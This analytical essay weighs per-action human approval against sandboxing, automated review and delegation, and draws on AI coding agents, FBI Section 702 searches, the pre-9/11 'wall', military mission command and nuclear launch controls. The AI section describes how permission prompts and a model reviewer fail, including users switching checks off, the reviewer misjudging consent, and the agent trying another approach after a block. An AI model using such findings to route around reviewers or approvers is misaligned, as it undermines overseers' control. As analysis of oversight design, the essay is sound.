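Users often turn off approval requests they find tiresome. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31 reports, some of which are among those 80, the requests didn't make clear what the command would do. These reports can't show how risky it is to turn the checks off, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

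A company that measures oversight by counting its approval steps may therefore overestimate how much it has. If the retailer required approval for every refund, the approver might write a rule that accepted them all, and no refund would be reviewed.

Limiting what an agent can access reduces how often it must ask for approval while keeping it constrained. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox that lets Claude Code change files only in the current project folder and connect only to approved servers. Within those limits, Claude Code can run commands without asking. In Anthropic's own use, the sandbox cut permission requests by 84%.

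Auto mode goes further by letting the model reviewer decide on most of the riskier actions. If the reviewer blocks one, Claude usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic says business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although the teams that chose it may differ from others.

Asking people for approval less often can also make a system safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and finds that, when reviewers tire, a system is safest if it escalates only some actions. Suppose 15 of the retailer's 25 forbidden actions each day are among the 50 that look most suspicious. An approver who reads only those 50 and catches 80% of the forbidden ones stops 12. If the approver has to read all 500 actions and the catch rate falls to 40%, they stop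 only 10, despite reading ten times as much.

The benefit depends on choosing the right 50, and people don't fully agree on which actions are risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers labelled 125 agent actions, and their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, so that people can oversee them effectively, in proportion to the risk and the system's autonomy. The Act does not make a person approve each action an AI system takes. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance,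 two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

These requirements did not yet apply in December 2026. They were due to take effect on 2 August, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into products from 2 August 2028, as the leasing industry federation Leaseurope reports. The delay was partly meant to give companies the relevant standards and guidelines before the requirements apply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

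The retailer's refund and payment agents would probably not count as high-risk, though an agent that decided which customers could buy on credit might. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a company would have trouble relying on staff who approved requests without reading them.

### The case for asking a person each time

Individual approval makes it clear who is responsible, because the record shows who agreed to the action and could have refused it. Approvers who expect to answer for mistakes also have a reason to look for them. This works only if the approver could have seen the problem. In the example of the auditor's file, a short request would have hidden the relevant fact, so it would be unfair to blame the approver.

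The user may also be the only one who can say whether the agent has permission. In most of the dangerous actions that Anthropic's model reviewer missed, it identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't clearly allow the agent to overwrite the project's history. Asking the user settles this, if they read the question.

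The strongest reason for individual approval is that some actions are rare, very harmful and impossible to undo. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation when the next step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If one supplier payment in 10,000 sent an irrecoverable $500,000 to a fraudster, the average loss would be $50 per payment. An approver who caught only 13.6% of the frauds would save an average of $6.80 per payment, while 50 seconds of their time would cost about 56 cents at $40 an hour.

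That calculation assumes there is no other check. If a model reviewer has already stopped 89% of the frauds, the remaining loss averages $5.50 per payment. An approver who catches 5% of the remaining frauds, as Anthropic's testers did, saves 28 cents per payment, which is half of what the approval costs. An approver who catches half of them saves $2.75. Adding human approval to a good automatic reviewer is therefore worth the cost only if the approver is much more attentive than those testers were. At 100 payments a day, a fraud would reach the approver about once in 100 days, and the approver would have to read carefully through thousands of genuine payments in between.

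## What intelligence agencies show about restricting and approving access

Intelligence agencies often need to act urgently, yet they restrict access to information more tightly than almost any other organisation, so their history helps test whether strict control always causes delay. They have had serious delays, but in the best-known case officials refrained from steps that the rules allowed.

### Compartmentation

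Compartmentation means dividing secret information so that people can see only the part they need for their work. In the United States, a security clearance isn't enough to read a classified document. President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526 also requires a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know", meaning that the person needs that particular information to do an authorised job. Agencies keep separate access lists for their most sensitive sources. The retailer applies the same principle by giving its refund agent no credentials for the supplier account.

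Agencies restrict access mainly to limit how much a single traitor or careless employee can reveal. Suppose half a million people can read a set of files, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^500,000, or 39%. Dividing the files into 100 compartments, each open to 1% of the readers, leaves the chance of a leak unchanged but reduces what each leaker can take by 99%.

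Without such limits, Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, was able to search the bureau's case files for his own name to find out whether colleagues were investigating him. The FBI arrested him in February 2001.

Compartmentation can also do harm without making anyone wait for approval. People who hold a useful fact may not know who needs it, and those who need it may not know it exists. Nobody then requests it, so measuring how long requests take would not reveal the problem.

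### The wall before September 2001

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or FISA, created a special court that can approve surveillance of foreign powers and their agents. The requirements for FISA surveillance differ from those for an ordinary criminal wiretap. Judges and Justice Department lawyers worried that prosecutors would use FISA to avoid the criminal rules, so they limited its use to cases where the primary purpose was to gather foreign intelligence.

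In July 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures for contact between FBI intelligence investigators and prosecutors. According to *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), the procedures regulated how investigators shared information but did not forbid sharing, and they did not cover contact between two FBI agents. In practice, the Justice Department office that handled FISA applications took control of what reached prosecutors, and a senior FBI official warned agents that too much sharing could end their careers. Many agents came to believe that they could not give criminal investigators any intelligence, and people called this barrier "the wall".

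The Commission traced its effects in the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who later helped hijack the plane that struck the Pentagon. In January 2000 the CIA followed him to a meeting of suspected al-Qaeda members in Malaysia and learned that he had a US visa. In March it learned that his companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The CIA put neither man on the State Department's watchlist at the time.

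On 11 June 2001 an FBI analyst, whom the Commission calls "Jane", met the agents investigating the bombing of the USS Cole, which had killed 17 American sailors. She had reports from the National Security Agency (NSA) that linked Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East. The reports carried a notice that criminal investigators could not see them without the Justice Department's permission, so she did not share the information. The agents knew of the facility from an earlier case and would probably have taken a strong interest in Mihdhar.

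In late August, FBI analysts discovered that Mihdhar had re-entered the country on 4 July. On 28 August, Jane sent the New York office a request to find him, marked "routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond. One of the Cole agents read it and asked to join the search. Jane told him that the wall barred him because he was a criminal investigator, and that he should destroy his copy. After consulting an FBI lawyer, she told him that only intelligence agents could look for Mihdhar or attend an interview with him, and he replied angrily that someday someone would die.

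The office gave the search to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He checked local records and a hotel, and on 11 September he asked the Los Angeles office for help.

The Commission concluded that everyone involved had misunderstood the rules.

| What officials believed | What the rules allowed |
|---|---|
| A criminal investigator could not search for Mihdhar | He could do so as part of the existing Cole investigation |
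| Looking for Mihdhar as a criminal suspect required a new criminal case | No new case was necessary |
| The Cole agent could not use the NSA's information | He could, because the NSA had approved passing it to him by late August |

In June, a rule required Jane to get permission before sharing the NSA reports. Getting permission could have caused a delay, but the rule did not require her to withhold the reports indefinitely. By August, the remaining obstacle was a mistaken belief about what the rules said.

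Mihdhar might have escaped detection even without the wall. The Commission thought investigators would have needed luck as well as skill to find him in time. The episode is good evidence that confusion kept experienced people out of the search, but weaker evidence that this confusion allowed the attacks to happen.

Congress loosened the purpose requirement in October 2001. In November 2002, the appeals court for FISA cases ruled that the original law had never required the primary-purpose test that the wall was based on.

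### Wider sharing and the leaks of 2010 and 2013

After the attacks, the Commission urged agencies to share information by default, and in 2004 Congress ordered the government to build systems for doing so. The State Department made many of its diplomatic cables available on a classified military network. This helped analysts find information without knowing whom to ask.

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied more than 250,000 of those cables and several hundred thousand military reports, and gave them to WikiLeaks. Much of the material had nothing to do with her work. The State Department responded by cutting the military network off from its cable database, so people who had used the cables properly lost access too.

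The harm is hard to measure. The leak embarrassed diplomats and exposed people who had spoken to them in confidence, but the retired general who led the Pentagon's review testified at Manning's sentencing in 2013 that he had no specific example of anyone killed because their names were in the documents.

Edward Snowden, a contractor at the NSA, took a much larger collection in 2013, which the House Intelligence Committee later put at more than 1.5 million documents. His case is weaker evidence about the sharing reforms, because he worked as a system administrator, which gave him unusual access to the agency's computers. The NSA announced that administrators would need a second person present for some sensitive work, a deeper constraint on a small group. Snowden's disclosures also led Congress to end the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, a result that many people valued,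 so counting the disclosures only as a loss would be incomplete.

Both leaks involved bulk copying as well as broad access. An analyst may need to search a large database but rarely needs to copy all of it. A limit on bulk downloads, or an alarm triggered by them, could have reduced the losses while leaving ordinary searches as fast as before. The risk of looser access therefore depends partly on which other controls are in place.

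### Garicano and Posner on intelligence failures

*Intelligence Failures* (Luis Garicano and Richard Posner, 2005) uses organisational economics to examine the September 2001 attacks and the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Organisational economics studies how an organisation's structure affects what its members know and what they have reason to do.

Before September 2001, different people held pieces of information that nobody put together. Specialists can't send everything to everyone, because colleagues have limited time to read it. Someone has to judge what matters to another unit, and officials may gain little from helping a rival agency. Removing a legal barrier to sharing doesn't solve these problems.

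The Iraq failure involved too much agreement. Analysts who know what their colleagues think may give too much weight to the common view and too little to their own evidence. Several agencies can then reach the same conclusion without having checked it independently. Closer integration could make scattered facts easier to combine but also make this error more likely. A company that puts several gates in series has a similar problem if its reviewers make the same mistakes.

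This account explains why both secrecy and sharing can fail, but it doesn't predict how much delay a given rule will cause. The FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages provide better evidence about delay, because officials counted the searches before and after changing the rules.

### The FBI's searches for Americans' data

Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008, lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The agencies also collect messages that Americans exchange with those targets.

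FBI staff can search the messages the bureau receives, which come from only about 3% of the targets. They can search by an American's name or email address if they have specific reasons to expect the search will find foreign intelligence. "American" here includes permanent residents and some companies and associations.

The FBI originally designed its systems so that staff would not miss a threat. Every search included Section 702 data unless the user excluded it, and staff could search thousands of names in one batch with a single justification. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) describes the resulting improper searches for protesters, members of Congress and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In 2018 the FISA court found that the FBI's search procedures, as staff applied them, violated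 the law and the Constitution.

The FBI then added several constraints. In June and August 2021 it changed its two main systems so that searches included Section 702 data only if users chose to include it. From June it also required a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches. That autumn it replaced a menu of standard reasons with a text box where users had to explain each search for an American in their own words. At first they had to do this before seeing the results, but from September 2023 they had to do it before running the search.

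In April 2024 Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve in advance every search for information about an American, unless the search could help avert a threat of death or serious injury. The FBI allowed only lawyers to give this approval. Congress also ordered the Justice Department to audit each of these searches within 180 days.

| Twelve months ending in November | Searches for Americans | Main changes during the period |
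|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | None of those described above |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Deliberate opt-in, approval of large batches, reasons in the user's own words |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Senior approval for searches about politicians and journalists |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Approval of all batches, penalties for repeated negligence |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Approval and audit of every search for an American |
| 2025 | 7,413 | No comparable change |

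### What the search counts measure

The older figure of 3.4 million searches for 2021 isn't comparable with later counts because it includes duplicates, as CyberScoop notes. ODNI began removing repeated searches in its report for 2022 and recalculated the earlier years. The year 2021 was also unusual because 1.9 million searches came from one investigation into foreign hackers trying to break into American infrastructure.

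Batches inflate the figures in another way. If a batch contains 49 foreigners and one American, the FBI counts all 50 searches as searches for Americans. When it runs fewer batches, the total can fall much more than the number of Americans searched for does.

The increase in 2025 is hard to interpret for the same reason. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) treats it as substantial, while ODNI calls it slight. The FBI ran 3,486 approved searches in batches that year. If every batch included an American, they could account for almost half of the 7,413 searches, and a few long lists could explain the whole increase.

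Even so, searches of Section 702 data have fallen sharply since 2021, and much of the decline came from a change that didn't make anyone wait for approval. The FISA court compared three-month periods before and after investigators had to deliberately opt in to searching this data, and found no other apparent explanation for the steep drop. Many of the earlier searches had included the data by accident. Preventing those accidental searches protected people's privacy without stopping investigators from doing anything they had intended.

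### Compliance and its limits

Compliance also improved. The share of reviewed searches that failed the legal standard fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022. In the year after April 2024 it was 0.7%, or 68 of 9,089 searches, a total that includes repeats and is therefore higher than the published count. Of those 68 searches, 37 failed only because of typing errors, and 18 because the user lacked enough facts to justify the search. Another 49 searches met the standard but lacked the required approval. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, puts overall compliance at 98.9%.

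The earlier rates come from samples, while the latest covers every search that staff labelled as a search for an American. The audit can miss searches that were mislabelled or never recorded. In 2024 Justice Department lawyers discovered that a filter in the FBI's main system let users pick out the messages of particular people without recording a search. The FBI turned the filter off in early 2025 and later restored it with the usual controls.

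Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that such filters undermine the official figures. It says the FBI, the CIA and the NSA all used them to read Americans' messages outside the normal rules, and that the government is withholding a court ruling on the practice. Nobody has published a count of the missing searches, so the true compliance rate is uncertain.

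### What the approvals cost investigators

FBI staff told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that lawyers generally approved ordinary searches promptly. The low volume may be one reason, since the 9,089 searches averaged only 175 a week nationwide. If staff had wanted to run as many searches as in 2022, lawyers would have had at least 13 times as many to review, and waits might have been much longer.

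Approval took much longer for sensitive searches, such as those about politicians or journalists, which went to the FBI's deputy director. Some requests waited for weeks or months. Paul Abbate, the deputy director for most of the period, said he read each one closely and considered whether a less intrusive method would work. He refused a few, but the FBI kept no record of refusals, so nobody can calculate how often he blocked a search that should have gone ahead.

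Several officials were more worried that the FBI was missing threats because employees weren't requesting searches they no longer thought were worth the trouble. They mentioned long forms, repeated questions from two sets of auditors, and fear of losing access after an honest mistake, a penalty some employees called "FISA jail". Many searches find nothing, which makes the paperwork harder to justify.

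The evidence for this worry is anecdotal. None of the interviewees who ran searches said they were reluctant themselves, though some had heard of colleagues who were. Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department had analysed why searches declined, and the inspector general does not identify an attack that the FBI missed as a result. But a compliance rate can't show whether the worry is justified, because it covers only the searches that people ran.

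Requiring approval doesn't always discourage people. One field office required written reasons and a lawyer's approval for every Section 702 search, including those about foreigners. Staff there said the lawyers could handle the work and agents liked having protection if their decisions were later questioned.

### The law in December 2026

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. The law allows it until the FISA court's current annual authorisation expires (McDaniel, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, 2026). The Brennan Center calculates that this will happen on 17 March 2027 (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026).

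Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the House had voted 235 to 191 in April to extend the law until 2029, but the Senate voted 52 to 47 in June against taking up the bill. In November the director of national intelligence testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. He still wanted a quick renewal, in case companies stopped cooperating.

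National security officials want Congress to act before the new Democratic majority takes office in January, because that majority would probably impose stronger warrant requirements, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026). As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include a renewal in the annual defence bill.

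Civil liberties groups want a judge to approve searches for Americans, which would move approval outside the FBI. If all 7,413 searches in 2025 had gone to the FISA court, each of its eleven judges would have received about 13 a week. That would add heavily to their work, though less so if emergencies were exempt or if a warrant were required only when a search finds something and an agent wants to read it.

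### Surveillance that begins before a court rules

Since 1978, FISA has allowed the attorney general to authorise emergency surveillance without waiting for the court if the facts would justify an ordinary order. The attorney general must notify a judge at the time and then apply for an order. The deadline for the application was originally 24 hours. Congress extended it to 72 hours in 2001 and to seven days in 2008.

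If the court refuses, the surveillance must stop, and the government generally can't use what it learned as evidence. It can use information about Americans without their consent only if the attorney general approves and the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury. These limits reduce the harm from a mistaken authorisation but can't restore the privacy of people whose calls someone has already heard.

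The government used this power much more after September 2001. Attorney General John Ashcroft told the Senate in March 2003 that he had authorised more than 170 emergency cases since the attacks, over three times as many as in the previous 23 years. The increase suggests that the exception met a need for speed, but it doesn't show how many hours the exception saved or how many applications the court later refused.

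Postponing the court's decision until after surveillance begins doesn't remove every approval needed beforehand. In January 2006 Attorney General Alberto Gonzales argued that emergency authorisation was still too slow for some surveillance, because lawyers at the NSA and the Justice Department had to be satisfied before the attorney general could approve it. He was defending a secret programme that had bypassed the FISA court, so he had a reason to emphasise the delay, but these internal approvals could indeed slow surveillance down.

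The FBI has rarely used a similar exception for batch searches. Of the 243 batches it ran between March 2022 and May 2025, only three went ahead in an emergency without prior approval. The exception may still be valuable if those few cases are urgent, and it lets an agency keep a strict rule for ordinary searches without delaying emergency ones.

### When the rule causes the delay

One test of whether a rule itself causes a delay is whether the delay would remain if everyone understood the rule and knew whom to contact. The FBI's most sensitive searches would still have been delayed, because only one senior official could give the final approval and careful consideration took time. The legal work before emergency surveillance is also part of the rule, as was the permission Jane needed in June 2001.

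Excluding the Cole agent in August 2001 fails this test, because he could have joined the search at once if his colleagues had understood the rules. The CIA's silence in early 2000 also fails it, because nobody took responsibility for putting Mihdhar on a watchlist, even though no wall between intelligence and criminal work prevented the agency from doing so. Unclear rules also delayed oversight. EPIC (2022), a privacy group, describes an inspector general's report that FBI and Justice Department lawyers disagreed about basic definitions. Poor communication between them then led to long delays in telling the FISA court about improper searches.

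The decline in FBI searches is harder to classify. Forms and approvals are part of the rules, so oversight directly creates the work they require. The fear of punishment for an honest mistake is partly a misunderstanding, since the FBI sometimes lets people keep their access after a typing error. But *Section 702 By the Numbers* says that staff involved in any violation lose access immediately while the FBI reviews it, which would give a careful employee good reason to worry.

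Strict rules and confusion can reinforce each other. An official may be disciplined for sharing a file or running a search improperly, but seldom has to explain doing nothing. When a rule is unclear, it is therefore safer to assume that it forbids the action. Before 2001, FBI agents had the same reason to hold back because they had been warned that sharing information could end a career. Clearer guidance would help, but people may remain too cautious if their employer punishes improper actions and ignores the harm from failing to act.

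## What military command shows about approval and delegated authority

Soldiers often have less time to wait for permission than intelligence officials do, so armies have experimented for two centuries with letting junior commanders decide for themselves. They have also placed some of the strictest controls on nuclear weapons.

### Mission command

On 14 October 1806 Napoleon fought part of the Prussian army at Jena, believing he faced all of it. The larger part was about 20 kilometres away at Auerstedt, where Marshal Louis-Nicolas Davout defeated it with a single corps and no help from Napoleon. Prussian reformers spent the following decades looking for a way to command large armies spread over wide areas. They concluded that officers on the spot often understood a battle better than the general staff did.

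Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, promoted a method called *Auftragstaktik*, or "mission tactics". A superior set the goal, the resources and the time available, and subordinates chose how to reach the goal. They could depart from earlier orders if the situation had changed. Moltke thought a commander who kept intervening took over other people's work and could not finish his own. The German army wrote the method into its regulations in 1888.

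Mission command is the modern American version. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) defines it as an approach that lets subordinates make decisions as far as the situation allows. The superior writes a short statement, called the commander's intent, of the operation's purpose and intended result. Orders then tell each unit what to do, when, where and why, but not how. The manual lists seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance.

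One of its examples comes from the American Civil War. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him and to damage the enemy's resources. Grant left the method to Sherman but asked to see the plan as early as possible, and Sherman sent it within a week. This gave Grant one review before the campaign began, and he left the daily decisions after that to Sherman.

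The manual advises commanders to vary how tightly they control subordinates. Control should be tighter when several units must act in close sequence, as when helicopters land troops under fire. Pursuing a retreating enemy calls for more initiative. Legal or ethical ambiguity, weak training and low trust also affect how much freedom subordinates should get. Commanders remain responsible for what their subordinates do, whatever they delegate.

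This leaves a lot to judgement. Hill and Niemi (2017) object that mission command favours decentralised decisions from the start but gives officers no tools for deciding where control should sit. The U.S. Army has also had trouble practising mission command. General Stephen Townsend, then head of the command that writes Army doctrine, said many soldiers found the idea confusing or insincere, according to the Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*.

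### Why the search for certainty slows headquarters

Senior commanders have good reasons to keep decisions for themselves, since they see more of the war and answer for the result. But Martin van Creveld, an Israeli military historian, argued in *Command in War* (1985) that their desire for certainty can be self-defeating. Commanders who are unsure what is happening ask for more reports. Units have to write the reports, staffs combine them and senior officers find time to read them. The battle changes in the meantime, so the commanders are still unsure and ask for more.

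Van Creveld thought an organisation short of information could only process more of it or arrange its work so that each part needs less. He favoured the second approach. His main cautionary example was the Vietnam War, in which American headquarters gathered more data than their staffs could interpret.

*Command and Control Theory*, a chapter of US Marine Corps doctrine, argues that every headquarters that handles a report delays it and distorts it a little. If only the top level can decide, information has to travel all the way up and orders all the way down, and the system falters when communications fail. The chapter accepts detailed central control for procedural or technical tasks but not for fighting in general.

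Better communications may not help. Roman (1997) argues in *The Command or Control Dilemma* that they tempt headquarters to make more decisions themselves. In the 1991 Gulf War, the order assigning aircraft to targets ran to 5,000 pages and took three days to produce. The Strategy Bridge's *The Myth of Mission Command* makes the same complaint, describing large headquarters in Iraq and Afghanistan that endlessly demanded information and so focused inward instead of on the enemy.

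These critics all favour decentralisation, but the Gulf War fits their case poorly. The three-day order combined thousands of flights, tanker aircraft and radar escorts into one plan, and the air campaign it directed was very successful. Central planning responded slowly to moving targets, but squadrons planning separately would have needed another way to coordinate all those flights.

### The special operations task force in Iraq

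General Stanley McChrystal took command of a special operations task force in October 2003. Its main enemy was al-Qaeda in Iraq, a network with no single leader or base whose loss would destroy it. The raiding teams were skilled but often sat idle for days waiting for intelligence, while captured documents and computers lay unexamined in storage rooms, according to the Modern War Institute's *Rapid and Radical Adaptation in Counterinsurgency*.

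McChrystal started by sharing information much more widely. Every forward team joined a daily video briefing on operations and intelligence, and people could look up current priorities on an online portal. He sent liaison officers to other units and to agencies in Washington. By 2007 the briefing reached thousands of people at up to 72 sites.

In his book *Team of Teams* (2015), McChrystal recalls that subordinates used to wake him to approve strikes, though he rarely knew more about the target than they did. He then explained how he reached such decisions and let others make them, provided the action was neither illegal nor immoral. He expected leaders at every level to act without seeking guidance. A team could now question captives, learn of another target and raid it the same night.

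McChrystal, quoted by the blog Isegoria, said there were 18 raids in Iraq in August 2004 and 300 in August 2006. His consulting firm, McChrystal Group (2014), uses the same figures. Resources also grew over the same period.

| | Early in McChrystal's command | Later in the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Raids in Iraq per month | 18 | About 300 |
| Surveillance aircraft | One drone and one helicopter | Dozens |
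| Interrogation staff | About 12 | More than 100 |

We can't tell how much of the 17-fold rise came from delegation. If teams had been idle mainly because they lacked intelligence, letting them launch raids without approval would have achieved little until the aircraft and interrogators arrived. Collins's *Dismantling al-Qaida in Iraq* lists the added surveillance and interrogation capacity alongside the changes in organisation. But ten raids a night would have been hard to sustain if each had waited for one general's approval, so delegation and the added capacity probably depended on each other.

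The main account is McChrystal's own, and its most favourable claim is the hardest to check. He writes that he expected delegated decisions to be faster but worse, and found them at least as good. The number of raids doesn't show how often a team entered the wrong house. More raids also didn't bring quick results. Coalition deaths averaged more than 900 a year from 2004 to 2007 and fell to 322 only in 2008, after the United States had sent more troops and many Sunni tribes had turned against al-Qaeda.

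### Authority to approve air strikes

Armed forces have often kept approval of air strikes at a high level because a strike can't be undone, whereas a mistaken raid can end with an apology and a released prisoner. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had to approve any planned strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. Michael Gordon reported in The New York Times that July that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and Rumsfeld had approved them all. Commanders may, however, have held back plans they expected him to refuse.

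When the United States began bombing Islamic State in 2014, Iraqi requests for support generally went to command centres in Baghdad or Erbil, where a general had to approve each strike. In December 2016, two months into the battle for Mosul, Stephen Townsend, the coalition commander who later complained about the gap between doctrine and practice, let lower-ranking officers closer to the fighting approve strikes. US commanders maintained that the change affected only who applied the standards for a lawful strike and that the standards themselves stayed the same.

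Officers reported that strikes then came faster, though recorded response times would be stronger evidence. The course of the battle fits their account. Iraqi forces had stalled in eastern Mosul by mid-December, resumed the attack on 29 December and controlled the eastern half of the city by late January. However, they also received reinforcements, attacked from several directions at once and had American advisers nearer the front.

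Airwars, a group that tracks harm from air strikes, estimated that coalition strikes in Iraq and Syria killed at least 1,243 civilians in 2016 and at least 3,923 in 2017. Coalition aircraft released only 29% more bombs and missiles in 2017 (39,577, up from 30,743), so the estimated minimum number of deaths per weapon more than doubled. The coalition's own count is far lower, at about 1,400 civilian deaths for the entire campaign.

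Heavier urban fighting could explain much or all of this increase. In 2017 the battle moved into western Mosul, where the streets were narrower and Islamic State prevented hundreds of thousands of people from leaving, and then into the Syrian city of Raqqa. Strikes in these areas endangered more civilians regardless of who approved them. Separating the effect of urban fighting from that of the approval level would require comparing strikes approved at different levels in similar districts during the same weeks.

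The worst single case doesn't settle the question either. On 17 March 2017 an American aircraft dropped one 500-pound bomb on a building in western Mosul to kill two snipers. At least 105 civilians died. The US inquiry concluded that the bomb had set off explosives that Islamic State had placed inside, though some residents disputed this. The inquiry also found that neither the Iraqi troops nor the coalition knew that families were sheltering there, partly because bad weather had hindered aerial surveillance for two days. A general in Baghdad would have had no better view, so sending the request upward would have helped only if someone had used the delay to find out more.

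Planning and high-level approval didn't prevent a similar disaster in June 2015, before Townsend's change. Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, in northern Iraq, after a full targeting process. The explosives stored there destroyed much of the surrounding district and killed at least 70 civilians.

Better evidence that constraints can save lives comes from Afghanistan, where McChrystal took command in 2009. He had delegated decisions to subordinates in Iraq, but that July he issued a directive restricting air strikes on homes. The United Nations mission attributed 552 civilian deaths to air strikes in 2008, 359 in 2009 and 171 in 2010, even though the number of foreign troops and the intensity of the fighting both grew. The directive changed what commanders could strike more than who approved the strikes, so it isn't a direct test of who should hold authority.

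Tighter control also led to deaths. On 8 September 2009, insurgents ambushed Afghan troops and their American advisers near the village of Ganjgal. Officers at a distant operations centre refused or delayed requests for artillery, and helicopters took more than an hour to arrive. Five Americans died as a result of the battle. An Army investigation blamed poor leadership at the operations centre, where senior officers were absent and those on duty didn't understand what was happening.

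Simple arithmetic shows why the same commander might reasonably delegate raids and restrict bombing. Suppose an enemy group stays in one place for an average of two hours and is equally likely to leave at any moment. The chance that it is still there after t hours is

e^(−t/2)

In an invented example, a local commander decides in 15 minutes and identifies the target correctly 70% of the time, while a headquarters takes three hours and is right 95% of the time. The enemy is still there in 88% of cases after 15 minutes but in only 22% after three hours, so the local commander hits the enemy in 62% of cases and the headquarters in 21%. But the local commander also bombs the wrong building in 30% of cases, compared with 5% for the headquarters. Delegation is therefore better only if a mistaken strike does less than about 1.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good. A raid that can end without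 bloodshed will meet that condition far more often than a bombing in a crowded city.

### Nuclear weapons

The first order to use atomic bombs delegated broad authority. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) recounts that the directive of July 1945 ordered General Carl Spaatz to bomb one of four Japanese cities after about 3 August, and to drop more bombs as they became ready. The secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved it, and the documents suggest that President Truman took little part. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman forbade any further atomic attack without his permission. A 1948 policy reserved the decision for the president, who still holds that authority.

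Feaver and Geers (2017), in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, describe the always/never dilemma. Political leaders want nuclear weapons always to be available when they order an attack, even after a surprise strike on Washington, and never to go off by accident or without authority. A measure that serves one demand often harms the other, because a lock that stops a rogue officer might also stop an obedient one. Leaders also want far more civilian control over these weapons than they have over ordinary ones.

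War on the Rocks distinguishes the authority to order an attack from the physical ability to carry it out. In the United States, one person holds the authority, but the two-person rule divides the ability so nobody can launch a weapon alone. Five underground crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles. Both officers in a crew must turn their keys together, and at least two crews must do this before the missiles will launch.

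Requiring two crews out of five can serve both demands at once. Suppose each crew carries out a genuine order with a probability of 0.9, and has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting a launch without one. If the crews act independently, the chance that at least two carry out a genuine order is

1 − 0.1⁵ − 5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ = 0.9995

The chance that at least two crews attempt an unauthorised launch is about one in 100 billion. Both figures are better than those for a single crew. The calculation fails if somebody sends a false order that looks real, because every crew would then make the same mistake.

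These checks take little time because planners prepare the attack options in advance and crews rehearse their roles constantly. The order is a short coded message, which the crew compares with codes in its safe. The officers check only whether the order is genuine, which is much quicker than judging whether it is wise. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, estimated in 2016 that land-based missiles could leave their silos about five minutes after the president's decision, and submarine missiles could launch after about fifteen.

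Coded locks, which prevent anyone without the code from arming a weapon, work in a similar way. President Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962. Entering a code is quick, but the crew must first receive it. Blair later claimed that the Air Force had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977 so that they could never delay a launch. The Air Force denied this. If Blair was right, the missiles' strict official control had almost no effect in practice.

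Locks were also incompatible with another answer to the dilemma, delegating authority in advance. In 1957 President Eisenhower authorised certain commanders to use nuclear weapons when there was no time to reach him. Up to seven senior commanders held some such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. Feaver and Geers point out that such an officer needed everything required to issue a valid order, and so could make an unauthorised attack look authorised to everyone below. The arrangement was inexpensive and would have worked even if an enemy had destroyed Washington, but it relied entirely on the officer's integrity.

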